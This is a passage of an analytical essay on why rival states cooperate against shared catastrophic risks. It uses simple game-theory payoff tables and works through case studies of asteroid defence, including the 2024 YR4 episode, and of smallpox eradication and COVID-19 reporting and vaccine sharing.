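# When a shared catastrophic risk produces cooperation among competitors

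## The question, the terms and the cases

A shared catastrophic risk is a possible disaster that would seriously harm all the competitors in a rivalry, whoever caused it. Examples are nuclear war, a severe pandemic, the loss of the ozone layer and the impact of a large asteroid. Such a risk sometimes brings rivals together, as many people expect. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments that agreed on little else agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. They have done much worse on greenhouse gases. The question is why rivals cooperate on some shared risks and not others. It now arises for advanced AI too, because both states and companies compete to build it. Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the more capable ones that developers are working towards.

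Ronald Reagan put the hopeful view to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in November 1985. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Impromptu Toasts by the Two Principals* (1985), a declassified memorandum, Reagan said at dinner that news of aliens coming on Halley's Comet to attack the Earth would unite all the world's peoples. Two weeks later Reagan (1985), in *Remarks to the Students and Faculty at Fallston High School*, told a Maryland audience that he had made the same point to Gorbachev in private. He said of a threat from another planet, "We'd forget all the little local differences".

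Gorbachev (1987) replied publicly just over a year later in *Speech given by the General Secretary of the Central Committee*. He did not dispute the hypothesis, but he thought it was too early to worry about an invasion and more important to deal with the troubles already in "our common home", above all nuclear weapons.

That reply points to the weakness in Reagan's example. Neither superpower had made the aliens or could use them against the other. Nuclear weapons endangered both countries but also gave each of them power. In the Fallston speech Reagan repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but he also refused to bargain away the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned missile shield, which he called an insurance policy. Gorbachev thought the shield would lead to an arms race in space and raise the risk of accidental war. The two men agreed that nuclear war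 would be a catastrophe but disagreed about what each should give up to prevent it.

### What counts as cooperation

Cooperation here means that each party does more, or holds back more, than it would alone, because others do the same. This definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a party would have done alone.

In *After Hegemony*, the political scientist Keohane (1984) distinguishes cooperation from harmony and discord. In harmony, each government pursues its own interest without regard for the others, and its policies happen to help them anyway. Two countries that vaccinate their own citizens for their own sake also protect each other, and they would do so without ever meeting. Governments cooperate when their policies conflict, or could, and they adjust them to be compatible. If they don't try to adjust, the result is discord. Keohane's definition of cooperation is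 slightly wider than the one above because it includes a government that adjusts without getting anything similar in return. But he is right that cooperation need not be friendly, since it often takes threats as well as promises.

A signed treaty is poor evidence of cooperation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, agreed with other scholars that states mostly keep their regulatory treaties, but did not find this as reassuring. They argued that compliance is often high because states write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

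Two measures are therefore needed, one for how much behaviour changed and one for how firm the arrangement is. The second has five steps:

| Step | What the parties do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Talking | Tell each other what worries them | The Geneva dinner, 1985 |
| 2. Sharing information | Pool evidence about the danger | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| 3. Voluntary pledges | Announce targets that bind nobody in law | The Copenhagen and Cancún climate agreements |
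| 4. Binding limits | Accept legal limits, with little to enforce them | The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases |
| 5. Binding limits with verification and penalties | Accept limits, checks on whether the others keep them, and a price for breaking them | The Montreal Protocol, with its trade sanctions |

A treaty at step five can change less than a voluntary pledge that the parties mean to keep. Still, the difference between steps four and five has mattered in practice. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), a paper on thresholds, the economist Scott Barrett blames the Kyoto Protocol's failure mainly on its lack of an enforcement mechanism.

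### Two games

Protection against a shared catastrophe is usually a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one party's use leaves no less for the rest. Whiteside (2009), in a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, gives the classic example of a lighthouse, which guides every ship, including those whose owners paid nothing. Each owner would therefore like to free ride, which means benefiting from protection that others pay for.

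In this example, two countries, A and B, can each contribute to a common protection. Each contribution subtracts 3 from the contributor's payoff and adds 2 to both countries' payoffs. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A does not | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B contributes, A gets 1 by contributing and 2 by free riding. If B does not, A gets −1 by contributing and 0 by staying out. Contributing leaves A worse off by 1 in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore stay out and get 0, although each would get 1 if both contributed. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because the more certain A is that B will contribute, the more certain A can be of getting 2 by free riding.

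A government can tax everyone in its country to pay for a public good such as a lighthouse. States have no such authority above them, so they fail to provide the common good when they play the dilemma only once, as Barrett (1999) explains. Two parties that deal with each other repeatedly and can watch each other have reason to keep their word, but cooperation gets harder to sustain as the number of parties grows.

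Suppose instead that the catastrophe happens if a threshold is crossed, and that it takes two contributions to avoid crossing it. Safety is worth 10 to each country, and contributing still costs 3.

| | B contributes | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A contributes | 7, 7 | −3, 0 |
| A does not | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B contributes, A now does better by contributing too, since staying out would forfeit 7. If B stays out, A would waste its 3. This is a coordination game, in which each party wants to contribute if enough others do. It has two stable outcomes, one good and one terrible, and the parties' problem is to end up in the good one. Here trust does help. If A puts the chance that B will contribute at *p*, contributing is worth 7*p* − 3(1 − *p*) to A, which is above zero whenever *p* is more than 0.3. A treaty can easily supply that much confidence. In such a case, Barrett writes, "nature herself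 enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". (He calls this coordination and keeps "cooperation" for the dilemma. Here the word covers both.)

Without an agreement, a worse catastrophe changes the outcome only if the danger is great enough that each country gains by contributing, whatever the other does. If the benefit of each contribution in the first table rises from 2 to 4, each country gains 1 by contributing. Both then contribute without an agreement, which Keohane would call harmony. If the benefit rises only to 2.9, a country still loses 0.1 by contributing. Free riding is much less tempting than before, but it is still the better choice, so both countries stay out and lose much more by failing to cooperate than they did when the benefit was 2.

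### Three ways for efforts to add up

Neither table specifies how separate efforts combine into protection. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that economists had usually added the efforts up, and that other rules apply to important cases. Suppose three countries make efforts of 5, 3 and 1. In a best-shot problem, protection depends on the strongest single effort, so they get 5. In a weakest-link problem, it depends on the weakest effort, so they get 1. In a joint-effort problem, it depends on the sum, so they get 9.

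Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a book about global public goods, uses much the same division. Anomaly (2009), another review of the book, illustrates it with examples. One country could deflect an asteroid alone. Polio eradication fails if a single country fails. Protecting the ozone layer and the climate requires most large emitters to take part, but not small ones such as Monaco.

Compared with cases where efforts simply add up, Hirshleifer found that parties fall less far short of the ideal amount under the weakest-link rule and further short under the best-shot rule. Someone who slacks in a weakest-link problem lowers everyone's protection, including his own, so he cannot free-ride. In a best-shot problem the second-best effort adds nothing, so everyone has a reason to wait for somebody else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this in a laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation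 of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the participants behaved much as expected.

This is probably the best theoretical support for Reagan's remark. Hirshleifer argued that people are unusually unselfish in disasters because the community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty, which is close to the weakest-link rule. Governments will not necessarily do the same. Under the weakest-link rule, every party has a reason to match the others, but one government that is too poor to act or does not care can undo the work of all the rest. The best-shot rule encourages free riding the most, but it is also the only rule under which a single determined country can protect everybody. Anomaly makes both points about asteroids, arguing that each capable country would gain more from a defence than it would cost, but would still rather another country paid.

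### Seven conditions

The games and the rules suggest where to look. Seven conditions seem most likely to decide whether rivals cooperate:

1. How many parties must act. One capable country might deflect an asteroid. To get rid of smallpox, every country had to be free of it.
2. Whether acting alone already pays. Ozone is the encouraging case. With antimicrobial resistance the incentive runs the other way: whoever uses the drug benefits now, and everyone shares the harm later.
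3. Whether the parties know where the threshold lies. This decides which of the two tables they are in, and climate change is the case that researchers have studied most closely.
4. Whether the others can exclude, punish or pay a holdout, a party that stays outside an agreement or refuses to act. Payment here means a side payment: money, technology or access that makes joining worth its while.
5. Whether restraint costs relative advantage, meaning power gained over a rival as distinct from benefit in absolute terms. Nuclear and biological weapons test this one.
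6. Whether each party can see that the others comply. The same weapons test it, since a missile silo is much easier to find than a laboratory.
7. Whether rivals accept the same facts. Reactor accidents show what a warning event can do here, that is, an accident, near miss or discovery that makes a future catastrophe look real to governments.

Some of these can turn one game into the other. Suppose that in the first table a country that contributes can shut a free rider out of trade, at a cost to the free rider of 2 and no cost to itself. Free riding on a contributor now brings 0 instead of 2, which is less than the 1 from joining. If nobody contributes, nobody imposes the penalty, and staying out remains the best choice. The dilemma has become a coordination game, in which countries need to get enough members to start.

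Rivalry can do the reverse. Keohane noted that governments may resist a deal that benefits everyone if it helps others more than themselves. If each country in the second table subtracts a fraction *w* of its rival's payoff from its own, contributing together is worth 7 − 7*w*, and letting the other contribute alone is worth 3*w*. Once *w* passes 0.7, staying out is better whatever the rival does, and a country that cared only about its lead (*w* = 1) would see no point in averting a disaster that hit both equally. Few governments are that extreme, but much weaker rivalry is enough to destroy an agreement that would benefit both sides.

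*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* (Jagers, Harring and colleagues, 2019) gives a broader list. It names four features that make a problem large in scale: the number of actors, distance in space, distance in time, and complexity. These features produce what the paper calls stressors, including anonymity, a lack of accountability, and uncertainty. Facilitators such as trust, communication and punishment counteract the stressors. Much of this list overlaps with the seven conditions. The number of actors is close to the first condition, accountability is close to the sixth, and complexity is much of the reason people dispute the facts.

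Jagers and colleagues discuss inequalities of power but give relative advantage no separate place in their scheme. Leaving it out is reasonable for fisheries but a serious omission for weapons. They also conclude that the larger the problem, the more it needs an outside third party to bring about joint action. A government can play that role for companies. States have no obvious candidate, and Jagers and colleagues concede that setting up a third party is itself a collective action problem, with its own free riders.

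### What a handful of cases can show

These cases were chosen because each shows one or two of the conditions unusually clearly, and because together they include successes, failures and some results that are hard to classify. Barrett (2016), in *Collective Action to Avoid Catastrophe*, used a similarly varied set, comparing climate change with the millennium bug, drug resistance and nuclear arms control to find out which circumstances matter and which only look as if they should. His 2013 model had an example of a circumstance that looks important but isn't, since uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be hardly changed what countries did. Uncertainty about the location of the threshold, however, usually wrecked coordination.

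The method is limited because seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and there are only about seven cases. Several conditions also tend to change together within a case. For example, Barrett credits much of the Montreal Protocol's success to its trade sanctions. Anomaly replies that substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals were cheap and effective, while substitutes for fossil fuels were not. The treaty had both the sanctions and the substitutes, so we cannot tell from it alone how much each contributed.

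States also choose which treaties to sign, and Downs and colleagues warned that this distorts any lesson drawn from how well they comply. If governments accept inspections mainly where they have little to hide, a series of well-inspected treaties is weaker evidence of what inspection achieves than it seems. Famous cases are a biased sample too, because dangers that officials handled quietly or never noticed do not become case studies. Where the feared catastrophe has not happened, as with nuclear war between the superpowers, it is hard to tell from the record whether good design or good luck prevented it.

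Jagers and colleagues are even more critical. They write that most of the evidence on collective action comes from small experiments and single case studies, which are neither very relevant to global problems nor representative of them. Using global cases addresses their objection about scale, but not their objection to relying on so few cases.

A few cases work well for refuting claims about when rivals cooperate. One failure among rivals who all knew the danger shows that knowing is not sufficient, and one success without a given condition shows that the condition is not necessary. Cases can also show the steps by which rivals reached an agreement, which gives some idea of whether rivals elsewhere could take the same steps. Seven or eight cases are too few to measure how much each condition matters, so any estimates of that are judgements.

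## Asteroid defence: when one country can protect everyone

Deflecting an asteroid is close to a pure best-shot problem, in which the strongest single effort protects everyone. A spacecraft hits the asteroid years before it is due to reach the Earth and changes its speed very slightly. This adds up to a shift of thousands of kilometres, so the asteroid misses. Nobody gains by letting an asteroid hit, whereas countries that burn coal get cheap energy in return for the damage to the climate.

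Suppose astronomers put the chance that a large asteroid will hit at 1%. An impact would cost country A $1 trillion, and for $2 billion A can launch a mission with an 80% chance of working. The mission reduces A's expected loss by 0.01 × 0.8 × $1 trillion = $8 billion, so A has an expected net gain of $6 billion even if it pays the full cost. In general, a country does better by launching alone than by accepting the risk whenever *psL* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of an impact, *s* the mission's chance of success, *L* the country's own loss and *c* the cost. With these figures, A does better by launching alone whenever *p* is above 0.25%.

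Country B has just as much at stake and the same technology. Once A has launched, B's mission would matter only if A's failed, which makes it worth 0.2 × $8 billion = $1.6 billion to B, less than it costs. The payoffs in billions of dollars, compared with nobody acting, are:

| | B launches | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A launches | 7.6, 7.6 | 6, 8 |
| A does not | 8, 6 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this a game of chicken. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each country would rather the other paid, but here each would pay if the other didn't. They don't need a treaty, although they may waste years waiting for each other to pay. If the chance of an impact rises above 1.25%, a second mission is also worth its cost, so both countries launch.

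### What exists so far

The United States pays for much of the search. NASA funds the ATLAS survey telescopes, which the University of Hawai'i runs, and plans to launch the NEO Surveyor space telescope no earlier than September 2027. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review that NASA assigned to a visiting air force colonel, reports that NEO Surveyor and the new Rubin Observatory should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current instruments do.

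Two international bodies grew out of UN recommendations in 2013. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, connects observatories with the specialists who calculate orbits. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which the European Space Agency (ESA) chairs, is for space agencies that might help deflect an asteroid. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *SMPAG* lists NASA, China's CNSA and Russia's Roscosmos among the group's members, along with the space agency of Ukraine, which Russia has been fighting since 2022.

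The agencies have few obligations as members. Under the rules SMPAG (2015) set out, each agency pays for its own activities and may leave at any time. SMPAG's *Terms of Reference* (2019) describe its purpose as exchanging information and developing options, which puts it at about step two of the five steps from talking to enforceable limits. According to SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025), CNSA attended that October and reported on its work, NASA sent recordings during a US government shutdown, and Roscosmos was not represented.

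So far only NASA has deliberately moved an asteroid. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a body about 160 metres across, at about 6 kilometres per second. Dimorphos had been circling a larger asteroid every 11 hours and 55 minutes, and the impact shortened each orbit by about 33 minutes. The mission cost roughly $325 million. ESA then sent a spacecraft, Hera, to inspect the result. Hera has reached Dimorphos, and ESA's *Watch live* (2026) lists the first close-up images for 25 November 2026.

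China wants to run its own test. Ling (2026), in *China plans to hit an asteroid with a Mach 26 projectile*, reports that a team under CNSA's chief scientist for planetary defence is aiming for an impact in 2029 or 2030, at more than 9 kilometres per second. DART changed one asteroid's path around another, whereas the Chinese team wants to change an asteroid's path relative to the Earth, or even break it up. The likely target, 2015 XF261, is only about 30 metres across, and a second spacecraft would study it for months before the impact. Sun (2026), in *China eyes first kinetic impact test for asteroid defense*, reports that the project is still limited to simulations and feasibility studies. In April 2025 Chinese scientists were proposing a launch around 2027.

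If China only wanted protection, it could leave asteroid defence to NASA. It may want a backup, or may not want to depend on Washington to decide which asteroids are worth deflecting. It probably also wants prestige and practice at hitting small, fast objects in space. Whatever its motives, the rivalry adds to everyone's protection because each country gets ahead by becoming better at deflecting asteroids.

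### The test of early 2025

On 27 December 2024 the ATLAS telescope in Chile detected an asteroid, now called 2024 YR4, two days after its closest approach to the Earth. Telescopes in Arizona and Australia confirmed the find within hours, as did an independent astronomer in Japan with a 26-centimetre reflector. Three centres, at NASA, at ESA and in Italy, independently calculated the orbit and found a chance of about 0.05% that the asteroid would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

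The figure then climbed for seven weeks, although the asteroid had not changed course. If an asteroid is equally likely to pass at any point on a line a million kilometres long, and the Earth, about 13,000 kilometres wide, is somewhere on that line, the chance of a hit is 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. When the line becomes so short that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost nothing. Astronomers should therefore expect the probability to rise for a while even when an asteroid is going to miss.

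IAWN must warn the UN when an object more than about 10 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. It did so on 29 January, for the first time outside an exercise. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the probability at 1.3% and the size at 40 to 90 metres, with blast damage possible up to 50 kilometres away. The UN office passed the warning to member states the next day. On 5 February SMPAG decided it was too early to recommend a space mission and planned to look again around the end of April, when the asteroid would fade from view. This was sensible, since waiting would lose little time and the danger would probably disappear.

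NASA's estimate of the probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025, when ESA's stood at 2.8% and the Italian centre's at 2.3%. New data from the Very Large Telescope in Chile halved the probability the next day, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). By 24 February, when IAWN issued its *Final Notification* (2025), the probability had fallen to 0.004%. The James Webb Space Telescope later measured the asteroid at about 60 metres across. The asteroid still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon until new Webb observations in February 2026 ruled that out, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*.

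At least 63 observatories and other instruments supplied more than 500 observations to the Minor Planet Center, a public clearing house. Detection is closer to a joint-effort problem than deflection is, because telescopes in different places can cover gaps in each other's observations and expose each other's errors. When wildfires closed NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in January, one of its analysts kept working from his home in Idaho, and the two European centres provided a check that NASA badly needed. Anyone with the skill could recalculate the orbit from the public measurements, which may be why no government seems to have disputed the danger.

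The episode was a weak test of cooperation between rivals, though. The experts Borzych lists as contributors all worked for American or European institutions, and he notes that language barriers have long hampered reporting from observatories in parts of Asia. His review is also NASA's account of its own success. *Enabling Planetary Defense* (2026) is more critical, and describes what the public saw as "a plan to make a plan" without clear responsibility for protecting anyone. It adds that a Chinese state agency was reportedly recruiting experts for its own planetary defence taskforce at the time.

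A best-shot problem is also easy to solve only if someone is ready to act. NASA engineers worked out that a reconnaissance spacecraft could in theory leave in December 2025 and reach the asteroid in February 2027, but Brent Barbee, who led the analysis, said that nobody could yet put together a mission that fast.

### Whose risk, and who decides

In the example at the start of this section, the countries with rockets were also in danger. The possible impact points of 2024 YR4 ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. Of the countries in those regions, only India has sent spacecraft to another planet, and its space agency was an observer at SMPAG, not a member. SMPAG had no African or South American members.

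An asteroid of this size might destroy a city and leave most of the world unharmed. Suppose that an impact abroad would cost country A only $50 billion in lost trade and emergency aid. At a 1% probability, the same $2 billion mission is worth only $0.4 billion to A, so A does not launch it. Ten countries that cannot deflect the asteroid themselves lie under its possible path, each equally likely to be hit and each with $500 billion to lose. Deflection is worth $0.4 billion to each of them, or $4 billion in all. Together they would gain by paying A the missing $1.6 billion, but each would rather the other nine paid, so the free-riding problem returns.

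A government that did act might make things worse for somebody else. Pushing an asteroid along its path slightly changes when it arrives, and because the Earth is moving too, the predicted impact point moves across the Earth's surface before the asteroid is deflected enough to miss. A mission that pushes too weakly could move an impact from the Atlantic to West Africa. The effect of a push is hard to predict exactly. Sun reports that simulations of China's proposed test gave a shift of anywhere from hundreds to thousands of kilometres after a year, depending on the asteroid's composition and how efficiently the impact transferred momentum. With a real threat, an error of that size could change which country was hit.

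Nobody has settled who may take that gamble. Drube and Harris, in *Legal Issues in Planetary Defense*, asked SMPAG at what level of the UN a deflection could be authorised by national representatives, and whether a country acting in self-defence would need authorisation. In October 2025 SMPAG was still inviting China and Russia, among others, to name members for its legal working group. Romania's space agency was to propose criteria for where to aim a deflection, and had so far supplied one-page updates.

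Nuclear explosives make this harder. For a large asteroid, or one that astronomers discover late, they may be the only tool strong enough. Koplow's *Possible Use of a Nuclear Explosive Device in a Planetary Defense Mission* describes the legal conflict. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth or station them elsewhere in space, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions there, whatever their purpose. A government facing a certain impact would probably launch anyway. The greater difficulty comes earlier, when it wants to build and test such a device and its rivals have to take its word for what the device is for. For its own study of the nuclear option, SMPAG had only collected the existing literature.

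The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro raised the more basic objection, in *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994), that anyone who can steer an asteroid away from the Earth can also steer one towards it. According to *Paradoxes of planetary defence* in the London Review of Books, their most troubling point was that the ability to deflect asteroids could make an impact more likely. In a longer essay, *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, they accepted that the natural risk was real but judged the technology more dangerous.

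An asteroid a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, a probability of about 1 in 5,000 per century. Even perfect deflection could remove no more than that risk. If somebody is more likely than that to misuse deflection technology to cause such an impact, the world is safer without the technology.

Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* takes the opposite view, and is probably right about deliberate attacks. An asteroid would take years to arrive, would be visible to telescopes around the world, and would be very hard to aim at one country. States that want to destroy an enemy already have missiles that arrive in half an hour. If several countries can deflect asteroids, each can try to reverse another's deflection, which is a good reason not to leave the capability with one state. Botched deflections and false suspicions seem more likely than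 attacks, and rules about who may act would help with both.

### How much of this is cooperation

Some asteroid defence involves cooperation. ESA designed its Hera mission around an impact NASA was planning, and observatories coordinated their observations during the 2024 YR4 episode. Most of the rest is closer to what Keohane calls harmony. NASA would search for asteroids whether or not China did, and it tested deflection without asking its rivals for anything. No agency has had to give up a technology, accept inspections or let a competitor get ahead. Governments would have to bind themselves on who may authorise a deflection, where to aim it and when to allow a nuclear device, but they have agreed almost nothing on those points. Asteroid defence is therefore good evidence that one country will protect the others when its own safety justifies the expense, but very weak evidence that rivals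 will restrain themselves.

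## Smallpox and pandemics: when every country has to act

Smallpox killed roughly three in ten people who caught its severe form, and perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. It is still the only human disease that people have eradicated, as Cohen (2019) notes in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a review of the campaign's lessons for malaria. The Soviet Union and the United States both backed the campaign during the Cold War.

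Eradication is a weakest-link problem, so no country could rid the world of smallpox by acting only at home. Epidemiologists use "elimination" to mean no cases in a particular area and "eradication" to mean no cases anywhere, permanently. Sicuri, Evans and Tediosi (2015) explain in *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* that a country that has eliminated a disease can drop its defences only after the disease is eradicated. Both superpowers had eliminated smallpox by the 1950s, yet they went on vaccinating because one infected traveller could start a new outbreak. Health officials called the constant reinfection of one country by another "ping-pong smallpox".

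Within countries, too, a government could vaccinate most of its people and still have outbreaks in the places its vaccinators had missed. WHO first advised governments to vaccinate at least 80% of the population, and then everybody. Finally, it advised them to look for outbreaks and concentrate vaccination there. Cohen reports that many governments resisted this last change despite evidence that it was more efficient.

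### What the superpowers gave and what they got back

The Soviet Union proposed the smallpox campaign in 1958, and an American, Donald Henderson, directed it from 1966. *Rethinking malaria* (Ohiri, Aniebo and Akinlade, 2022) reports that the Soviet Union produced more than 1.5 billion doses of vaccine over 20 years, for use in 45 countries. President Lyndon Johnson approved $35 million from the United States over five years. At one or two cents a dose, the Soviet vaccine would have been worth $15 million to $30 million, so the two countries probably contributed similar amounts.

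Few people at WHO expected the smallpox programme to succeed. Campaigns against malaria, yellow fever and hookworm had already failed. Cohen repeats Henderson's story that WHO's Director-General wanted an American in charge so that the Americans would get the blame if it failed. The programme survived partly because both superpowers supported it and trusted Henderson.

Rivalry did little harm here because neither side lost power by helping. Soviet doses used in India did not weaken the United States, and they let Americans stop vaccinating sooner. Each government may also have wanted the credit, which would have given it a reason to contribute more.

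Foreign donors spent $98 million on eradicating smallpox, and the countries that still had the disease spent $200 million. The economist Scott Barrett put the ratio of benefits to costs at more than 400 to 1. He probably compared the whole world's savings with the donors' spending alone. Counting the other $200 million would cut the ratio to about 130 to 1. Rich countries had been spending about $350 million a year on vaccination and border checks, so they recovered the donors' $98 million in under four months.

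Even so, some governments had to be persuaded. In 1960 a WHO conference urged all countries with smallpox to run their campaigns at the same time. Brazil, which had the most cases in the Americas, declined, as did many African countries. According to Cohen, they changed their minds largely because of money. WHO had a dedicated smallpox budget from 1967, and even small grants persuaded governments to take part. They had reasons to hesitate. In Ethiopia smallpox circulated in a mild form and famine was a much bigger problem, according to *Towards the endgame and beyond*, a paper on the last stages of elimination. Spending scarce money on smallpox there mainly helped other countries.

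### Four situations

Barrett's papers on eradication, as Sicuri and colleagues summarise them, describe four situations that a country can be in. To see how they differ, suppose that eliminating a disease costs a country 5. Elimination reduces cases at home, whatever other countries do. It also lets the country stop vaccinating, but only once the disease has gone everywhere.

| Situation | Gain from fewer cases | Gain from stopping vaccination | What it takes |
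|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The country acts alone | 8 | 4 | Nothing |
| 2. It wants to act but can't | 8 | 4 | Money, staff or expertise from abroad |
| 3. It acts if all the others will | 3 | 4 | Assurance that they will |
| 4. It doesn't gain even if all the others act | 1 | 2 | A payment of at least 2 |

If every country is in the first situation, no treaty is necessary. Barrett thought that rich countries were in this situation with smallpox and that India was in the second. In his view, eliminating the disease would have been worthwhile for India even if no other country did so, but India lacked the capability. The third situation is a coordination game, in which elimination costs a country 5 and is worth 3 if the disease survives elsewhere and 7 if it does not. In the fourth, the benefit of elimination is 2 less than its cost even if every other country succeeds.

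Suppose nine countries are willing to eliminate the disease and a tenth is in the fourth situation. If the tenth refuses, the other nine must go on vaccinating and lose 4 each, or 36 in all, when a payment of 2 would have persuaded it to take part. If some of the nine are in the third situation, they may expect this and never start. This is why Barrett recommended analysing an eradication campaign backwards, from its "last mile".

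The nine countries can easily afford the payment, but each is tempted to let the others pay, as the countries under an asteroid's path are, and the tenth country could demand far more than 2. The smallpox campaign largely avoided this difficulty because a few donors stood to gain so much that they could pay without waiting for the rest.

Measles is a harder case than smallpox. Sicuri and colleagues review estimates that eradicating it would cost Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Uganda more than twice as much as controlling it, though the cost per life saved would be about the same. Much of the extra benefit would go to rich countries, which would no longer have to deal with imported cases. An older study estimated that eradication would save the United States $45 million a year. Some diseases may not be worth eradicating on financial grounds. A study of malaria in eight countries estimated at most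 a 42% chance that elimination would save money over 50 years, although it would still save lives.

Smallpox was also an unusually easy target biologically. The virus had no animal host, and the vaccine gave long-lasting protection and withstood heat. Vaccinators learned to use a new forked needle in 15 minutes and could then vaccinate 500 people a day. Eradication is therefore good evidence that rivals can solve a weakest-link problem when the solution is cheap and takes no power from either of them.

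### Why governments hide outbreaks

COVID-19 was also a weakest-link problem, but a country that could delay the virus and then vaccinate its own people first depended much less on the weakest link than a country facing smallpox did. *The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theoretic paper written early in the pandemic, starts from the premise that if one country relaxes its controls and causes an outbreak, all the others suffer. This is true, but countries can limit their exposure. New Zealand kept the virus almost entirely out for well over a year by closing its borders.

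The first difficulty is getting a government to report an outbreak. Suppose doctors find a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases that has a 10% chance of becoming an epidemic, and reporting it early would halve that chance. An epidemic would cost the country itself $5 billion and the rest of the world $200 billion. Reporting is worth $0.25 billion to the country and $10 billion to everybody else. If other governments respond with travel bans that cost the country $1 billion, the country is better off not reporting.

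China did roughly this with SARS, a coronavirus that appeared in Guangdong in November 2002. Officials did not report it to WHO until February 2003, after rumours had spread abroad, and they kept concealing cases in Beijing until April. The virus killed 774 people in about a dozen countries and territories. Cooperation was impressive once it began. Laboratories in several countries shared their results daily and identified the virus in about a month, and the outbreak was over by July.

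Governments rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005, partly because of SARS. The new rules, in force since 2007, bind almost every state. A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. WHO may also act on unofficial reports, such as news stories, and ask the government to confirm them, so a government gains less by not reporting an outbreak. A government that restricts travel more tightly than WHO advises must explain its reasons. The regulations contain no penalties for breaking these rules.

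The rules worked only partly during COVID-19. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice the Wuhan health authorities had posted online. On 11 January 2020 a Chinese scientist, Zhang Yongzhen, published the virus's genome through a foreign colleague, and laboratories around the world began using it to design tests and vaccines. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. Ohiri and colleagues credit the open sharing of sequences with speeding up the development of tests.

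South Africa's experience was more discouraging because its scientists did what the regulations intended. In November 2021 they reported a new variant, later named Omicron, within days of finding it. Britain, the United States, the European Union and others quickly restricted travel from southern Africa. Dutch scientists then found the variant in samples taken before the South African announcement. The bans hit the country that had looked hardest for new variants, and other governments could conclude that reporting one promptly might bring the same treatment.

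Blame can do as much harm as a travel ban. After Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origin of COVID-19 in April 2020, China imposed tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley, officially because of dumping. A WHO team that visited Wuhan in early 2021 reported with its Chinese counterparts that a laboratory accident was "extremely unlikely", but WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the question needed more investigation. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to a virus that had spread from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the records the group had requested, including early genetic sequences and information about the Wuhan laboratories. By then the CIA had come to favour a laboratory origin, with low confidence.

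Rivals could still develop vaccines without agreeing on where the virus came from. The dispute does more damage to prevention, because a laboratory leak would call for safer laboratories and an animal origin would call for safer animal markets. It also gives the next government with an outbreak another reason to withhold its records.

### Vaccines that a country can keep

Smallpox vaccine was cheap and plentiful, and a dose given abroad eventually saved money at home. COVID-19 vaccine was scarce in 2021, so a dose sent abroad left one fewer at home in the months when it mattered most. Knowing how to make a vaccine can be a public good, but a dose is a private good, which its owner can keep from everyone else.

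WHO, the vaccine fund Gavi and the research coalition CEPI set up COVAX in 2020 to buy vaccines for rich and poor countries together. They aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. COVAX delivered its billionth dose in mid-January 2022, when many rich countries were already giving third doses. Rich governments had bought most of the early supply directly from manufacturers. COVAX had also relied heavily on one Indian company, and India held back exports for much of 2021 during its own epidemic. By the time COVAX closed at the end of 2023, two years after its original deadline, it had delivered almost 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories.

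Many countries got their first doses through COVAX, but Ohiri and colleagues write that nationalism, particularly in rich countries, weakened the global effort. They report that governments and others mobilised about $11.7 trillion to control the pandemic and support their economies, while the World Bank approved $12 billion to help developing countries buy vaccines, tests and treatments. The rival powers also competed to give vaccines away, with China and Russia supplying many countries before Western donations arrived. That competition increased the supply, as it may for asteroid defence, but it let donors choose recipients for political reasons.

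### Protection with no end date

Countries could stop paying for the smallpox campaign once it ended, but watching for new diseases has no end date. Donors gave $98 million to eradicate smallpox. Paying that amount every year forever would be equivalent, at an interest rate of 3%, to paying about $3.3 billion once.

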